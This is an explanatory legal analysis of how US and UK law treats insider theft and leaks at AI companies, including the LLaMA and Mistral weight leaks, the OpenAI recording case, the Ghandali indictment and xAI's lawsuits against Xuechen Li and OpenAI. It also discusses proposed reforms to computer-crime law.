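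A competitor could run the stolen model in private, collect millions of its answers and train a new model on them. The new model's weights might bear no resemblance to the stolen ones, so comparing the two sets would not reveal the theft, and prosecutors would have to rely on emails, computer records or witnesses.

### Putting a value on the weights

To prove that model weights are a trade secret, prosecutors need only show that the weights have some economic value because they are secret. The amount matters mainly at sentencing.

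Training cost is the easiest figure to find, but it can badly overstate or understate the weights' value. Suppose a company spent $100 million training a model last year, and better chips and methods now let a competitor train an equally good one for $20 million. Stealing the weights would save the competitor only $20 million, and might save almost nothing if an equally good model were available for free. On the other hand, a company might spend $50,000 fine-tuning a published model on rare medical records and earn millions from the result.

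Market value is hard to establish because developers of secret models usually sell the models' outputs rather than the weights. A licence to a cloud company might provide a price, but only for limited use under the developer's conditions. Someone who buys stolen weights avoids those conditions but gets no updates, support or legal right to use them. An offer from such a buyer may be the best evidence of what the stolen file was worth to a competitor, though not of how much the owner lost.

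### No known prosecution over weights

As of 6 December 2026, no prosecutor in any country is publicly known to have charged anyone with stealing model weights as such. Searches in English, Chinese and Korean found no such case, though they could have missed a sealed indictment or a case reported only in another language.

The closest US cases concern material other than model weights. Ding took designs for chips and data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged* describes photographs of computer screens showing confidential information from Google and another company. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports allegations that an OpenAI employee uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files.

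The absence of charges is weak evidence that the EEA doesn't cover weights, because no weight thefts had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. But it means no criminal court is known to have decided whether weights are trade secrets.

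## Why is no one known to have been charged over the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights?

The most likely reason is that Meta had not kept LLaMA secret enough for a strong trade secret case. It had released the weights to thousands of outside researchers under a licence that did not require confidentiality, and the person who leaked them apparently did so without payment. Neither Meta nor any prosecutor is known to have explained why there were no charges, so any explanation has to be inferred from the facts of the leak and the wording of the statutes.

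### How the weights got out

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It offered access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories around the world (*Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). The licence allowed only non-commercial use.

According to The New York Times (2023), Meta's legal and policy teams objected when its researchers in Paris asked to publish LLaMA openly. They warned that people with bad intentions might use the model and that Meta would take the blame. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted to move fast after the success of ChatGPT, and Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 outside researchers. The company soon received more than 100,000 requests for access. Applicants gave Meta an email address and could download the files after passing its vetting, according to another New York Times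 article, republished by the NZ Herald.

On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who use a torrent download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so the owner has no single server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that an engineer compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone asked Meta on its GitHub page to add a torrent link.

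A faster way to get the files soon appeared. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn, was downloading the torrent when he found a working link to Meta's own servers in one of its files. Presser concluded that Meta had sent the link to the leaker, who had included it by accident, and published a script, *llama-dl*, that used it. Meta disabled the link within about two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the weights to another hosting service and changed the script to download them from there. Presser assumed that thousands of people used it. The four models totaled about 235 GB, according to the script's page.

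### How Meta and the Senate responded

Meta did not deny the leak. It told VICE that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but it defended its decision to share the model with researchers (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*).

Meta also sent copyright notices to get copies taken down. VICE reported one within days of the leak. In a notice to GitHub dated 20 March, a contractor acting for Meta (2023) complained about Presser's repository, which offered the download script. The contractor said that most of the copies other users had made of the repository also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. A company can send such a notice without going to court, and a website that ignores it risks liability for what its users post. But a notice to GitHub doesn't remove copies that people are sharing by torrent.

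On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They put "leak" in quotation marks and blamed Meta, which they said should have known from the "seemingly minimal protections" that LLaMA would spread widely. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop the weights from getting out. They also asked for any takedown notices or cease and desist letters. They did not ask who had leaked the weights or whether Meta had reported the leak to the authorities.

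Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, but told employees that Meta remained committed to open science, according to VentureBeat.

### Who leaked the weights

The leaker's identity is not publicly known. Analytics India Magazine reports that the poster used the pseudonym "llamanon" and that the leaked files included a code identifying the recipient.

The available evidence suggests that the leaker was someone Meta had approved to receive the weights, not a Meta employee. Presser reasoned that Meta sent download links to approved applicants, and the torrent contained one of those links. This outsider's inference is sensible, because an employee with direct access to the files would not have needed a link. Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source. Its remark about the approval process is consistent with either a recipient who shared the files or an applicant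 who lied to get them.

An approved recipient is still an insider, because Meta gave that person access. But nothing public supports calling the leak employee theft.

### Computer fraud

If the leaker was an approved recipient, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) almost certainly does not cover the original download, because Meta sent the link for the recipient to use. Posting the files afterwards may have broken the licence, but under *Van Buren*, misusing files that someone was allowed to obtain is not a CFAA offence.

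The question would be harder to settle if the leaker had invented a university post to get approved. Prosecutors could argue that Meta never really gave permission, because it was deceived about who was applying. A defence lawyer would answer that Meta chose to give the applicant access, and that lying on an online form is much like lying on a dating profile, which the Supreme Court did not want to make a federal crime.

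Prosecutors might have had a better CFAA case against people who used the leaker's link to download the weights from Meta's servers. Meta had not given those people access, and Presser acknowledged that it "may be illegal to knowingly use a private download link" meant for someone else. If Meta generated a separate link for each recipient, as Presser believed, the link worked much like a password. But it evidently worked for anyone who had it, so a court might decide that Meta had not restricted access. No prosecutor is known to have accused Presser or any other downloader of a crime.

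A charge of trafficking in passwords would probably fail even if a court treated the link as a password, because the offense requires intent to defraud and the leaker seems to have shared the link by mistake.

### Theft of trade secrets

Section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) is a better fit because it covers uploading and sending a trade secret without permission. But prosecutors would first have to prove that LLaMA's weights were still a trade secret when the leaker posted them.

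Meta took some measures to control the weights: it vetted applicants, apparently gave them individual links, and restricted what they could do with the model. But Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* contains no promise of confidentiality. It even lets recipients "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works of the Software" for their own non-commercial research, as long as they pass on the licence and a copyright notice. The licence also says that it and its documentation are the entire agreement on the subject, so Meta would struggle to rely on an unwritten understanding that recipients would keep the weights secret.

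The number of recipients matters less than what they agreed to. Many of the Google documents Linwei Ding took were open to far more people than LLaMA's weights were, but he had signed a confidentiality agreement, and the jury convicted him.

Meta had also offered the weights to industry laboratories, which were among the organisations best placed to profit from them. Prosecutors could reply that the licence barred commercial use and that Meta approved applicants individually. A jury might accept this, but the defence could point out that Meta had announced it was "publicly releasing LLaMA".

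It would be easier to prove that the leaker had no permission to post the weights. The licence allowed distribution only for the recipient's own non-commercial research, and an anonymous post on 4chan is hard to describe that way. A Stanford team that built a model called Alpaca on top of LLaMA was more careful, and held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*.

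The leaker's intent may be the largest obstacle. Section 1832 requires an intent to benefit someone economically, and there is no public evidence that the leaker asked for money or was helping a particular company. Analytics India Magazine reports that a torrent request on Meta's GitHub page included the link to Meta's application form, apparently to mock the application process. If the leaker wrote it, that suggests the leak was a prank or a protest more than an attempt at economic gain.

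Prosecutors would also have to show that the leaker intended to injure Meta or knew that the leak would do so. Meta was giving LLaMA away, so it lost no sales. It did lose control over who used the model, and anyone who posted the weights on 4chan must have expected that. But a defence lawyer could argue that loss of control alone is not the kind of injury the statute covers.

The required link to commerce is a smaller problem. LLaMA was a research model, but Zuckerberg was reorganising Meta to speed up its work on AI, and prosecutors could argue that the weights related to products the company intended to offer.

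A charge of attempted theft would not avoid the problem of secrecy. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the leaker reasonably believed the weights were secret, and a licence that allowed some distribution and never mentioned confidentiality would help the defence there too.

### Economic espionage and criminal copyright

Economic espionage would be hard to prove because the leak has no known link to a foreign government. Prosecutors could argue that anyone who posts a valuable file publicly knows that some foreign government will benefit. But that would turn almost any online leak of a trade secret into economic espionage, and the judge in Ding's case wanted much firmer evidence even though Ding had planned to sell services to Chinese state bodies. The charge would also fail if the weights were not a trade secret.

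A criminal copyright case would probably also be difficult, because it requires a valid copyright and wilful infringement. It is doubtful that copyright protects model weights at all, and a leaker could claim to have thought that the licence allowed sharing. Meta relied on copyright in its notice to GitHub, but for that it needed only a good-faith belief that the use was unauthorised.

The leak also doesn't fit any of the three kinds of criminal infringement well. The leaker is not known to have sought any money. Without a profit motive, a charge based on the many copies the torrent produced would depend on their retail value, and Meta provided the weights for free. Prosecutors might cite the prices of rival models, but companies such as OpenAI were selling access to their models, not the weights. LLaMA would also be hard to describe as a work being prepared for commercial distribution, because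 Meta had released it for research under a licence that ruled out commercial use.

These problems would remain even if Meta had known the leaker's name on the first day and wanted a prosecution.

### Practical obstacles

Meta could probably have found out whose link was in the torrent. Presser expected the company to check its list of links for a match. That would identify the approved recipient, but not necessarily the person who posted the files. The recipient might have shared them with a colleague, lost control of an email account or applied under a false name. Investigators could have looked into these possibilities with subpoenas and search warrants, but there is no public sign that they did.

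The leaker may also have been outside the United States, since Meta accepted applicants from around the world. The EEA might still apply if the leaker downloaded the weights from an American server, but prosecutors would have to get the suspect into an American court.

Meta had reasons not to press for charges. Prosecutors can bring a case without the victim's consent, but in a trade secret case they need the victim's help to prove how it protected the information. At trial, Meta's employees would have had to explain under oath how they vetted applicants and why the licence did not require secrecy. Two senators were already accusing the company of carelessness, and its chief legal officer had warned Zuckerberg that open release could attract regulators.

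A prosecution might also have alienated the researchers and developers whom Meta hoped to attract. Presser predicted that the company would "risk their ML reputation" by going after people who downloaded a model that it advertised as open source. The leaker was a less sympathetic target than the downloaders. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit AI laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak could damage trust between companies and the academics with whom they share models. Making an example of the leaker might have helped restore that trust, but Meta soon adopted a release policy that relied on it much less.

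Fortune (2024) reported that the leaked model had become popular with developers and that senior Meta researchers wanted a wide release for its successor. On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the torrent appeared, Meta made Llama 2 free for research and commercial use, Confino (2023) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*. Meta's *LLAMA 2 Community License* let people pass the model on if they included a copy of the licence.

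The release of Llama 2 did not excuse the earlier leak, because a court would judge the leaker by the facts in March 2023, but it would have made a prosecution much less attractive. Jurors would have heard that Meta was harmed when strangers got its weights for free, and that Meta later gave a newer model to almost anyone who wanted it. The judge would also have had trouble finding a financial loss, so any sentence would probably have been light.

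Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges like these, so they could still do so until about March 2028. There could also already be a sealed indictment. Neither seems likely, because the case is weak and Meta apparently isn't interested in a prosecution.

### The Mistral leak

A similar leak in January 2024 involved the French AI company Mistral. A model called "Miqu" appeared on 4chan, and The Decoder reports that it matched or beat Mistral's best openly available model in most of the tests users ran. Some users suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model as a publicity stunt.

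Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat. He said the leaked file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had built from Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

Unlike Meta, Mistral publicly said what kind of person was responsible. It evidently knew where the leak had come from, perhaps because of the watermark, so it probably had less trouble identifying the leaker. Mistral had also made the model for customers, which gave it a clearer commercial purpose than LLaMA. If those customers had promised to keep the weights confidential, Mistral could have had a better claim to a trade secret than Meta did. Its use of Llama 2 would not have ruled out that claim.

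But Mensch's mild response would have made a prosecution harder. He said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", which a defence lawyer would quote to argue that the company hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. He also called the employee over-enthusiastic, which implied that the motive was excitement about the model, not profit or a wish to hurt Mistral. Mensch may have been playing down an embarrassing leak, and Mistral may have settled the matter privately with its customer. No criminal charge over the leak is publicly known.

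## What other charges and lawsuits have followed alleged thefts at AI companies?

When prosecutors cannot prove that someone took a trade secret, or meant to help a foreign state, they can often charge related conduct, such as secret recording or destroying evidence. In February 2026 they charged three Silicon Valley engineers with obstruction as well as trade secret theft, and in October they charged an OpenAI engineer with eavesdropping. Companies can also sue. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a former engineer and then OpenAI, which had offered him a job. A judge dismissed the suit against OpenAI because xAI had not connected the alleged theft to anything OpenAI did.

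### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), security cameras had recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, near the room on several dates. He had no authority to use the room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations. The maximum sentence is five years.

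Prosecutors have described Saudi connections but have not said why Alfozan wanted the recordings. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) reports that they allege a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Prosecutors also said that a Saudi military official paid for the tickets Alfozan's wife and son used to leave the country the day after his arrest.

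Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. His lawyers said he had bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, to spend his paternity leave there. That timing undercuts the idea that he booked the trip to escape after planting the recorder, but it would help him less if prosecutors could prove that he had been recording colleagues since the start of September.

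By late October, investigators were considering an economic espionage charge, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). In November, Moon reported allegations that the defendant was affiliated with the Saudi government, had uploaded files to Dropbox and had photographed confidential material. Prosecutors also said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. According to a CNBC story quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026), these included dozens of recordings made at OpenAI in September, many with discussions of "what may be trade secrets".

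The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that he wrongly assumed their investigation was over.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk. He was troubled that the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay whatever bond the court set, which he compared to a blank cheque. On 24 November he agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. He was deciding on bail, so his remark is weak evidence of whether Alfozan planted the recorder. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan was to pay half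 the bond and three old friends were to guarantee the rest.

Prosecutors have since asked a judge to send the former OpenAI engineer back to jail because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. No trade secret or espionage charge against him was publicly known in early December 2026.

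### Why eavesdropping is easier to charge

The interception offence, in 18 U.S.C. § 2511, protects the privacy of conversations, so prosecutors need not show that the executives in the room discussed anything valuable. They must show that someone intentionally used, or tried to use, a device to capture speech that the speakers reasonably expected to be private. They must also show a link to interstate commerce, which is easy at a company like OpenAI.

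OpenAI found that the recorder's contents were encrypted. To prove a completed trade secret theft, prosecutors would have to identify particular secrets in the recordings, and they might need months to decrypt the files and have OpenAI's engineers listen to them. They can prove the eavesdropping charge without doing any of this, because trying to record is enough.

Prosecutors were also short of time. They arrested Alfozan three days before his flight, and Saudi Arabia has no extradition treaty with the United States. With a charge already filed, they could ask a judge to detain him while they investigated whether he had taken trade secrets.

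An eavesdropping charge would be less useful against someone who recorded their own meetings. Federal law generally allows a participant to record a conversation without telling the others, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. Alfozan had no right to attend meetings in the executive room, so the rule for participants is unlikely to help him with those recordings. If he took part in some of the conversations on his computer, though, prosecutors might have to prove what he planned to do with those recordings. But California law generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording.

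The alleged uploads and photographs are closer to ordinary trade secret theft. If prosecutors can show what the files contained and whom Alfozan meant to benefit, they could add theft charges without proving any Saudi involvement. Economic espionage would be harder to prove, because a job offer from a member of the royal family might explain why an engineer wanted the files but would not by itself show that he meant to help the Saudi government.

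### The Ghandali case

Federal prosecutors had more evidence of copying when they charged Samaneh Ghandali, her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi and her sister Soroor in February 2026. The indictment has fourteen counts: one of conspiracy to steal trade secrets, twelve of theft or attempted theft, and one of obstruction. The three are presumed innocent.

Samaneh worked on hardware security at Google, and Soroor was an intern there. Prosecutors allege that Samaneh sent more than 300 Google files to a foreign messaging service between 2021 and 2023, and that Soroor sent more than 35 in 2022. The files went to channels named after the three defendants. Khosravi had applied unsuccessfully to Google more than forty times and worked for the chip company that makes Snapdragon phone processors.

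The alleged Google secrets concern Tensor, the processor in the company's Pixel phones. Most involve security and cryptography, though some training materials described the chip's machine-learning accelerator. The case is therefore only partly about AI, and it does not involve the data-centre chips at issue in Linwei Ding's case.

In June 2022, Google's software detected that Soroor had downloaded files to a USB drive. She signed an affidavit saying she had deleted everything and had sent nothing outside the company. A year later, the software detected uploads by her sister Samaneh. Google cut off Samaneh's access, obtained a similar affidavit from her in August 2023 and dismissed her the next month. Prosecutors say both affidavits were false. Google nevertheless accepted the same kind of promise from Ding in December 2023.

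According to *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the couple then allegedly switched to photographing computer screens, which software that monitors file transfers does not detect. They allegedly photographed hundreds of screens over several months. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, Samaneh allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen, and one of her devices opened them while she was there.

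Prosecutors did not charge economic espionage, even though they say confidential files reached Iran. Carrying files into a country does not prove that anyone meant to benefit its government. In the indictment, prosecutors instead rely on a commercial theory, alleging that the defendants opened some of the secrets while working for Google's competitors or potential competitors. The judge's acquittal of Ding came six months later, so it cannot explain the choice.

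The obstruction count falls under 18 U.S.C. § 1512(c)(1), which covers corruptly destroying or hiding a record to keep it out of an official proceeding. Prosecutors allege that the defendants destroyed copied files and other records, and that Samaneh and Khosravi looked up how to delete messages and how long a phone company kept "messages to print out for court". The second search could help prosecutors, who must connect the destruction to a proceeding the defendants could foresee, even if that proceeding had not begun.

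Obstruction carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, twice the maximum for each theft count. Jurors could also convict on that charge even if they decided that the chip documents were not trade secrets. Lying to Google in an affidavit may help prove that someone was hiding a theft, but it is not the same crime as destroying evidence or lying to the FBI.

### Other charges an insider could face

Several federal charges can apply to an insider without proof that the information was a trade secret.

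| Charge | What the insider must have done | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| **Interception** (18 U.S.C. § 2511) | Secretly recorded other people's private conversations, or tried to | 5 years |
| **Foreign agent** (18 U.S.C. § 951) | Acted under a foreign government's direction without notifying the Attorney General | 10 years |
| **Wire fraud** (18 U.S.C. § 1343) | Used interstate communications in a scheme to get property by deception | 20 years |
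| **Obstruction** (18 U.S.C. § 1512(c)(1)) | Destroyed or hidden evidence to keep it out of an official proceeding | 20 years |
| **Export violation** (50 U.S.C. § 4819) | Wilfully sent controlled technology abroad without a required licence | 20 years |

Wire fraud is probably the charge with the widest reach. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions of a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who had leaked the contents of forthcoming columns to stockbrokers. It held that a company's confidential business information is property, and that an employee can commit fraud by pretending to protect it while secretly exploiting it. Asha, the imaginary engineer who copied her employer's weights to sell, did something similar. Her lawyer would reply that she broke a promise but deceived nobody, since the company gave her access for real work and she made no false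 statement to get it. Prosecutors have combined wire fraud and trade secret charges before. A jury convicted Xiaorong You, who stole drink-can coating formulas, of both, according to Beck Reed Riden.

Export law restricts technology based on its type and destination, regardless of who owns it. An engineer could break it by emailing controlled chip designs overseas or taking them abroad on a laptop. Showing them to a foreign national in the United States can also count as an export. The offence must be wilful, so prosecutors need evidence that the engineer knew the conduct was unlawful. Company paperwork can provide some of that evidence. The Ghandali sisters had signed an agreement to follow the export rules and a code of conduct warning that data on a laptop in their luggage "may be an export". Their indictment quotes both but contains no export charge.

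A foreign-agent charge requires a closer relationship with a state than economic espionage does. Under § 951, the person must have agreed to act under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, but prosecutors do not have to show that anything valuable was taken. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee who had looked up information about users, of acting as a Saudi agent. The charge would not have fit Ding's case, because nobody showed that the Chinese government was directing him. In Alfozan's case, prosecutors would need proof that he took instructions, and recruitment messages alone would not be enough.

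### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) describes xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who helped train its chatbot, Grok. In July 2025 Li sold about $7 million of xAI stock. On the day of the last sale, he allegedly copied trade secrets to his own devices, and three days later he resigned to join OpenAI.

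xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of its security logs. That was 17 days after the alleged copying, far sooner than Google discovered Ding's uploads. According to xAI, Li then admitted the theft in a handwritten note, with a criminal defence lawyer present. He handed over devices and let the company search his accounts, but xAI says he had changed the password to an important one and concealed others.

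xAI sued Li on 28 August. FBI agents had searched him, his home, his car and his hotel room the day before, according to his court filings. They took phones, computers and notebooks, and prosecutors told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation, as Beck Reed Riden explain. The timing suggests that xAI had already gone to the FBI, although someone else could have done so.

On 2 September xAI won a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a court can consider the matter more fully. It required Li to hand over devices and accounts, and barred him from any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its confidential information had been deleted. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and he never started work there.

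Li then refused to answer many of xAI's questions, citing the Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. Listing every account that held xAI's files might have given prosecutors proof that he had them. Judge Rita Lin ruled that he had to attend a deposition, which is questioning under oath before trial, but could claim the privilege one question at a time. Unlike a criminal jury, a civil jury may sometimes hold a defendant's silence against him, so Li risked losing the lawsuit by protecting himself from prosecution.

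Press reports of a ruling in xAI's other suit, in June 2026, mention no criminal charge against Li. The investigation may still be open.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had lured away employees as part of a scheme to get xAI's secrets. Eight engineers and executives had left xAI that summer, most of them for OpenAI. Li had allegedly uploaded all of xAI's source code to a personal cloud account, and another engineer had allegedly copied code and internal materials to his own device. Both had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

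Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), an owner must show that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant misappropriated it. Misappropriation means acquiring the secret when the defendant knows, or has reason to know, that someone got it by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent in circumstances that the statute describes. xAI had trouble with the misappropriation requirement because it alleged much more about what its employees did before they left than about OpenAI.

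Judge Lin, who was hearing both suits, dismissed the claims in February 2026. "Mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the copying, or that the employees used stolen files after joining OpenAI. Lin thought a looser rule would expose a company to liability whenever it hired someone who had improperly kept files from an old job. She added that xAI might have claims against a couple of the former employees.

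The restraining order had made xAI's case against OpenAI harder. It kept Li out of OpenAI, which reduced the risk that a competitor would use xAI's code, but xAI then could not argue that Li had used the code in his work there. That was probably a good trade, because a company would rather prevent the use of its secrets than sue over it afterwards.

Lin let xAI try again, and in March it filed a new complaint that relied partly on a presentation Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him. On 15 June she dismissed the suit with prejudice, so xAI cannot bring the same claims again unless an appeals court revives them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed trade secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI induced him to steal any. Lin considered it routine for an employer to ask candidates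 about earlier projects, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

xAI was in a difficult position. Evidence that OpenAI had used its code would be inside OpenAI, but a company usually has to make a plausible claim before a court will let it look there. Beck Reed Riden point out that this is particularly hard with AI, because an outsider can seldom tell from a model's behaviour what code went into making it. On the other hand, if hiring a rival's engineers were enough to open a company's files, competitors could use lawsuits to inspect each other's secrets and discourage people from changing jobs. I​n California, where public policy strongly favours employees' freedom to move, Lin's ruling was not surprising. Apple will face similar questions in its own suit accusing OpenAI of a campaign to steal its secrets, which Forlini (2026),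 in *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*, describes.

### Possession in civil and criminal law

Possessing a stolen trade secret can be a federal crime, even though Lin held in a civil case that mere possession is not misappropriation. Donald Olgado, for example, was convicted of possessing Applied Materials' files.

The criminal statute requires a guiltier state of mind than the civil one. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended to convert the secret, whereas in a civil suit it can be enough that the defendant had reason to know someone had obtained it improperly. An engineer who finds an old employer's files on a home computer and has no plans for them is unlikely to be liable under either statute.

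The person who copied the files is in a much weaker legal position than the new employer. If xAI's allegations are true, Li acquired its source code by improper means when he uploaded it, so xAI would not have to show that he used it. The copying alone could also be a crime if prosecutors proved the necessary intent. Accepting a job at a competitor would be evidence of that intent, though Li could say he only wanted samples of his own work.

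Criminal law would not have helped xAI's case against OpenAI. A corporation can be guilty of a crime that its employees commit within the scope of their work and at least partly for its benefit. But prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone acting for OpenAI knowingly received, sought or used the stolen code. Those are roughly the facts that xAI could not allege in a civil complaint.

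### Suing or going to the FBI

A company that discovers copying usually wants to stop anyone from using the files, and a lawsuit can do this quickly. xAI got its restraining order 22 days after it found the copying and five days after it sued. In extraordinary circumstances, the DTSA allows a judge to order a seizure without warning the defendant. But a judge may not use the DTSA to stop someone from taking a job merely because of what that person knows.

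The company also controls its own lawsuit. It chooses whom to sue and which secrets to identify, and it can settle privately if the defendant deletes the files and promises not to work on a competing product. In a criminal case, prosecutors make these decisions, and they may offer a plea deal that the company thinks is too generous or continue the case after the company has lost interest.

Suing has its own risks. The company pays for the case, and a court can make it pay the other side's legal fees if it sued in bad faith. OpenAI raised the possibility of xAI having to pay its fees, although such awards are rare and require more than a weak case. The matter may also still end up in criminal court. The judge in Waymo's suit against Uber referred the evidence to prosecutors, who later charged Anthony Levandowski.

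The FBI's main advantage is its power to search. Agents searched Ding's home the day after Google reported him, which no civil lawyer could have done. A search is especially useful when a suspect may have hidden copies, as xAI says Li did, or is about to leave the country. The rest of a prosecution is slow, and the jury convicted Ding more than two years after the referral.

A referral can also hinder the company's lawsuit. A suspect who might have cooperated in return for a settlement has good reason to say nothing, and a judge may pause the civil case until the criminal one is over. The FBI may hold the devices that the company wants to examine. A company in California should decide early whether to report the theft, because the state's ethics rules forbid lawyers from threatening criminal charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute.

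The company must then help prosecutors prove their case. Its engineers spend time explaining the technology to investigators, and its security staff have to defend their work in open court. At Ding's trial, Google's witnesses had to discuss how he had got past its security, an embarrassment that restitution does not make up for.

A company can both go to the FBI and sue, as xAI may have done with Li. A lawsuit warns the suspect, so letting agents search first leaves less chance for evidence to be destroyed. The company can then ask for an injunction as soon as the search is over. But if the immediate danger is that a competitor will use the files, waiting for the FBI could harm the company more than losing the chance of a prosecution would.

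## Should the law on insider theft be changed?

Most insiders who copy AI secrets for gain already commit a federal crime, so there is little reason to widen the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to catch them. The case is stronger for a new offence aimed at people who leak a model's weights without wanting anyone to profit, because the Economic Espionage Act (EEA) may not cover them. Other proposals would make economic espionage easier to prove, require companies to guard their secrets better, or lengthen sentences, though there is little evidence that longer sentences would prevent thefts.

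### Disloyal use of a computer

In January 2015 the Obama administration asked Congress to make it a crime under the CFAA to obtain information for a purpose that the user knows the computer's owner has not authorised. The draft excluded trivial cases by applying only if the information was worth more than $5,000, came from a government computer, or helped the user commit a felony. Congress did not pass it. The offence would have covered Nathan Van Buren, the police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money, and Asha, the imaginary engineer who opened a weights folder planning to sell its contents.

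The argument for the proposal is strongest when the information is private but isn't a trade secret. For example, an engineer at an AI company might read a former partner's chatbot conversations. The EEA does not protect the partner's privacy, and if the engineer was allowed to open the logs, the CFAA probably doesn't either.

Opponents, including the digital rights group EFF, want to keep the CFAA narrow to protect ordinary workers and researchers. The $5,000 threshold would reassure few people at an AI company, where almost any technical file could be worth more. A purpose test would also give legal force to a company's own rules about which purposes are forbidden. A researcher who broke a chatbot's terms of service by testing it for dangerous answers might have to rely on prosecutors' restraint. The Justice Department currently tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research,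 but it can change that policy.

Widening the CFAA could expose whistleblowers to prosecution. The immunity that Congress created in 2016 for confidential reports to officials covers liability under trade secret law but not under the CFAA. An engineer who opened a memo to show it to a regulator could therefore be guilty under a widened CFAA despite being immune under trade secret law.

The opponents have the better argument on model weights, because § 1832 of the EEA already covers an engineer who copies the weights to sell them. Congress could protect private records with a law specific to them, without changing the definition that applies to every office computer.

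### Britain's broader computer crime law

Britain has long had a broader rule. The leading case concerned Joan Ojomo, who worked for American Express in Florida. The company's system let her open any customer's account, but she was authorised to look only at accounts assigned to her. She looked at other accounts and passed the details to accomplices, who forged cards and withdrew cash. When the United States asked Britain to extradite one accomplice, Allison, the British courts had to decide whether Ojomo's conduct would have broken the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

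In a 1999 extradition case, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that permission to open some accounts did not amount to permission to open others of the same kind, even though no technical barrier separated them. To prove the basic offence of unauthorised access, prosecutors must show that someone used a computer to get access to a program or data without authorisation, and knew they had none. The offence now carries up to two years in prison.

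An American court could have convicted Ojomo of fraud. It is less clear whether it could convict her under the CFAA today. Her employer restricted which accounts she could open, not just why she could open them, so *Van Buren* does not settle the question. In the Third Circuit, which requires evidence of code-based hacking, a CFAA charge would probably fail.

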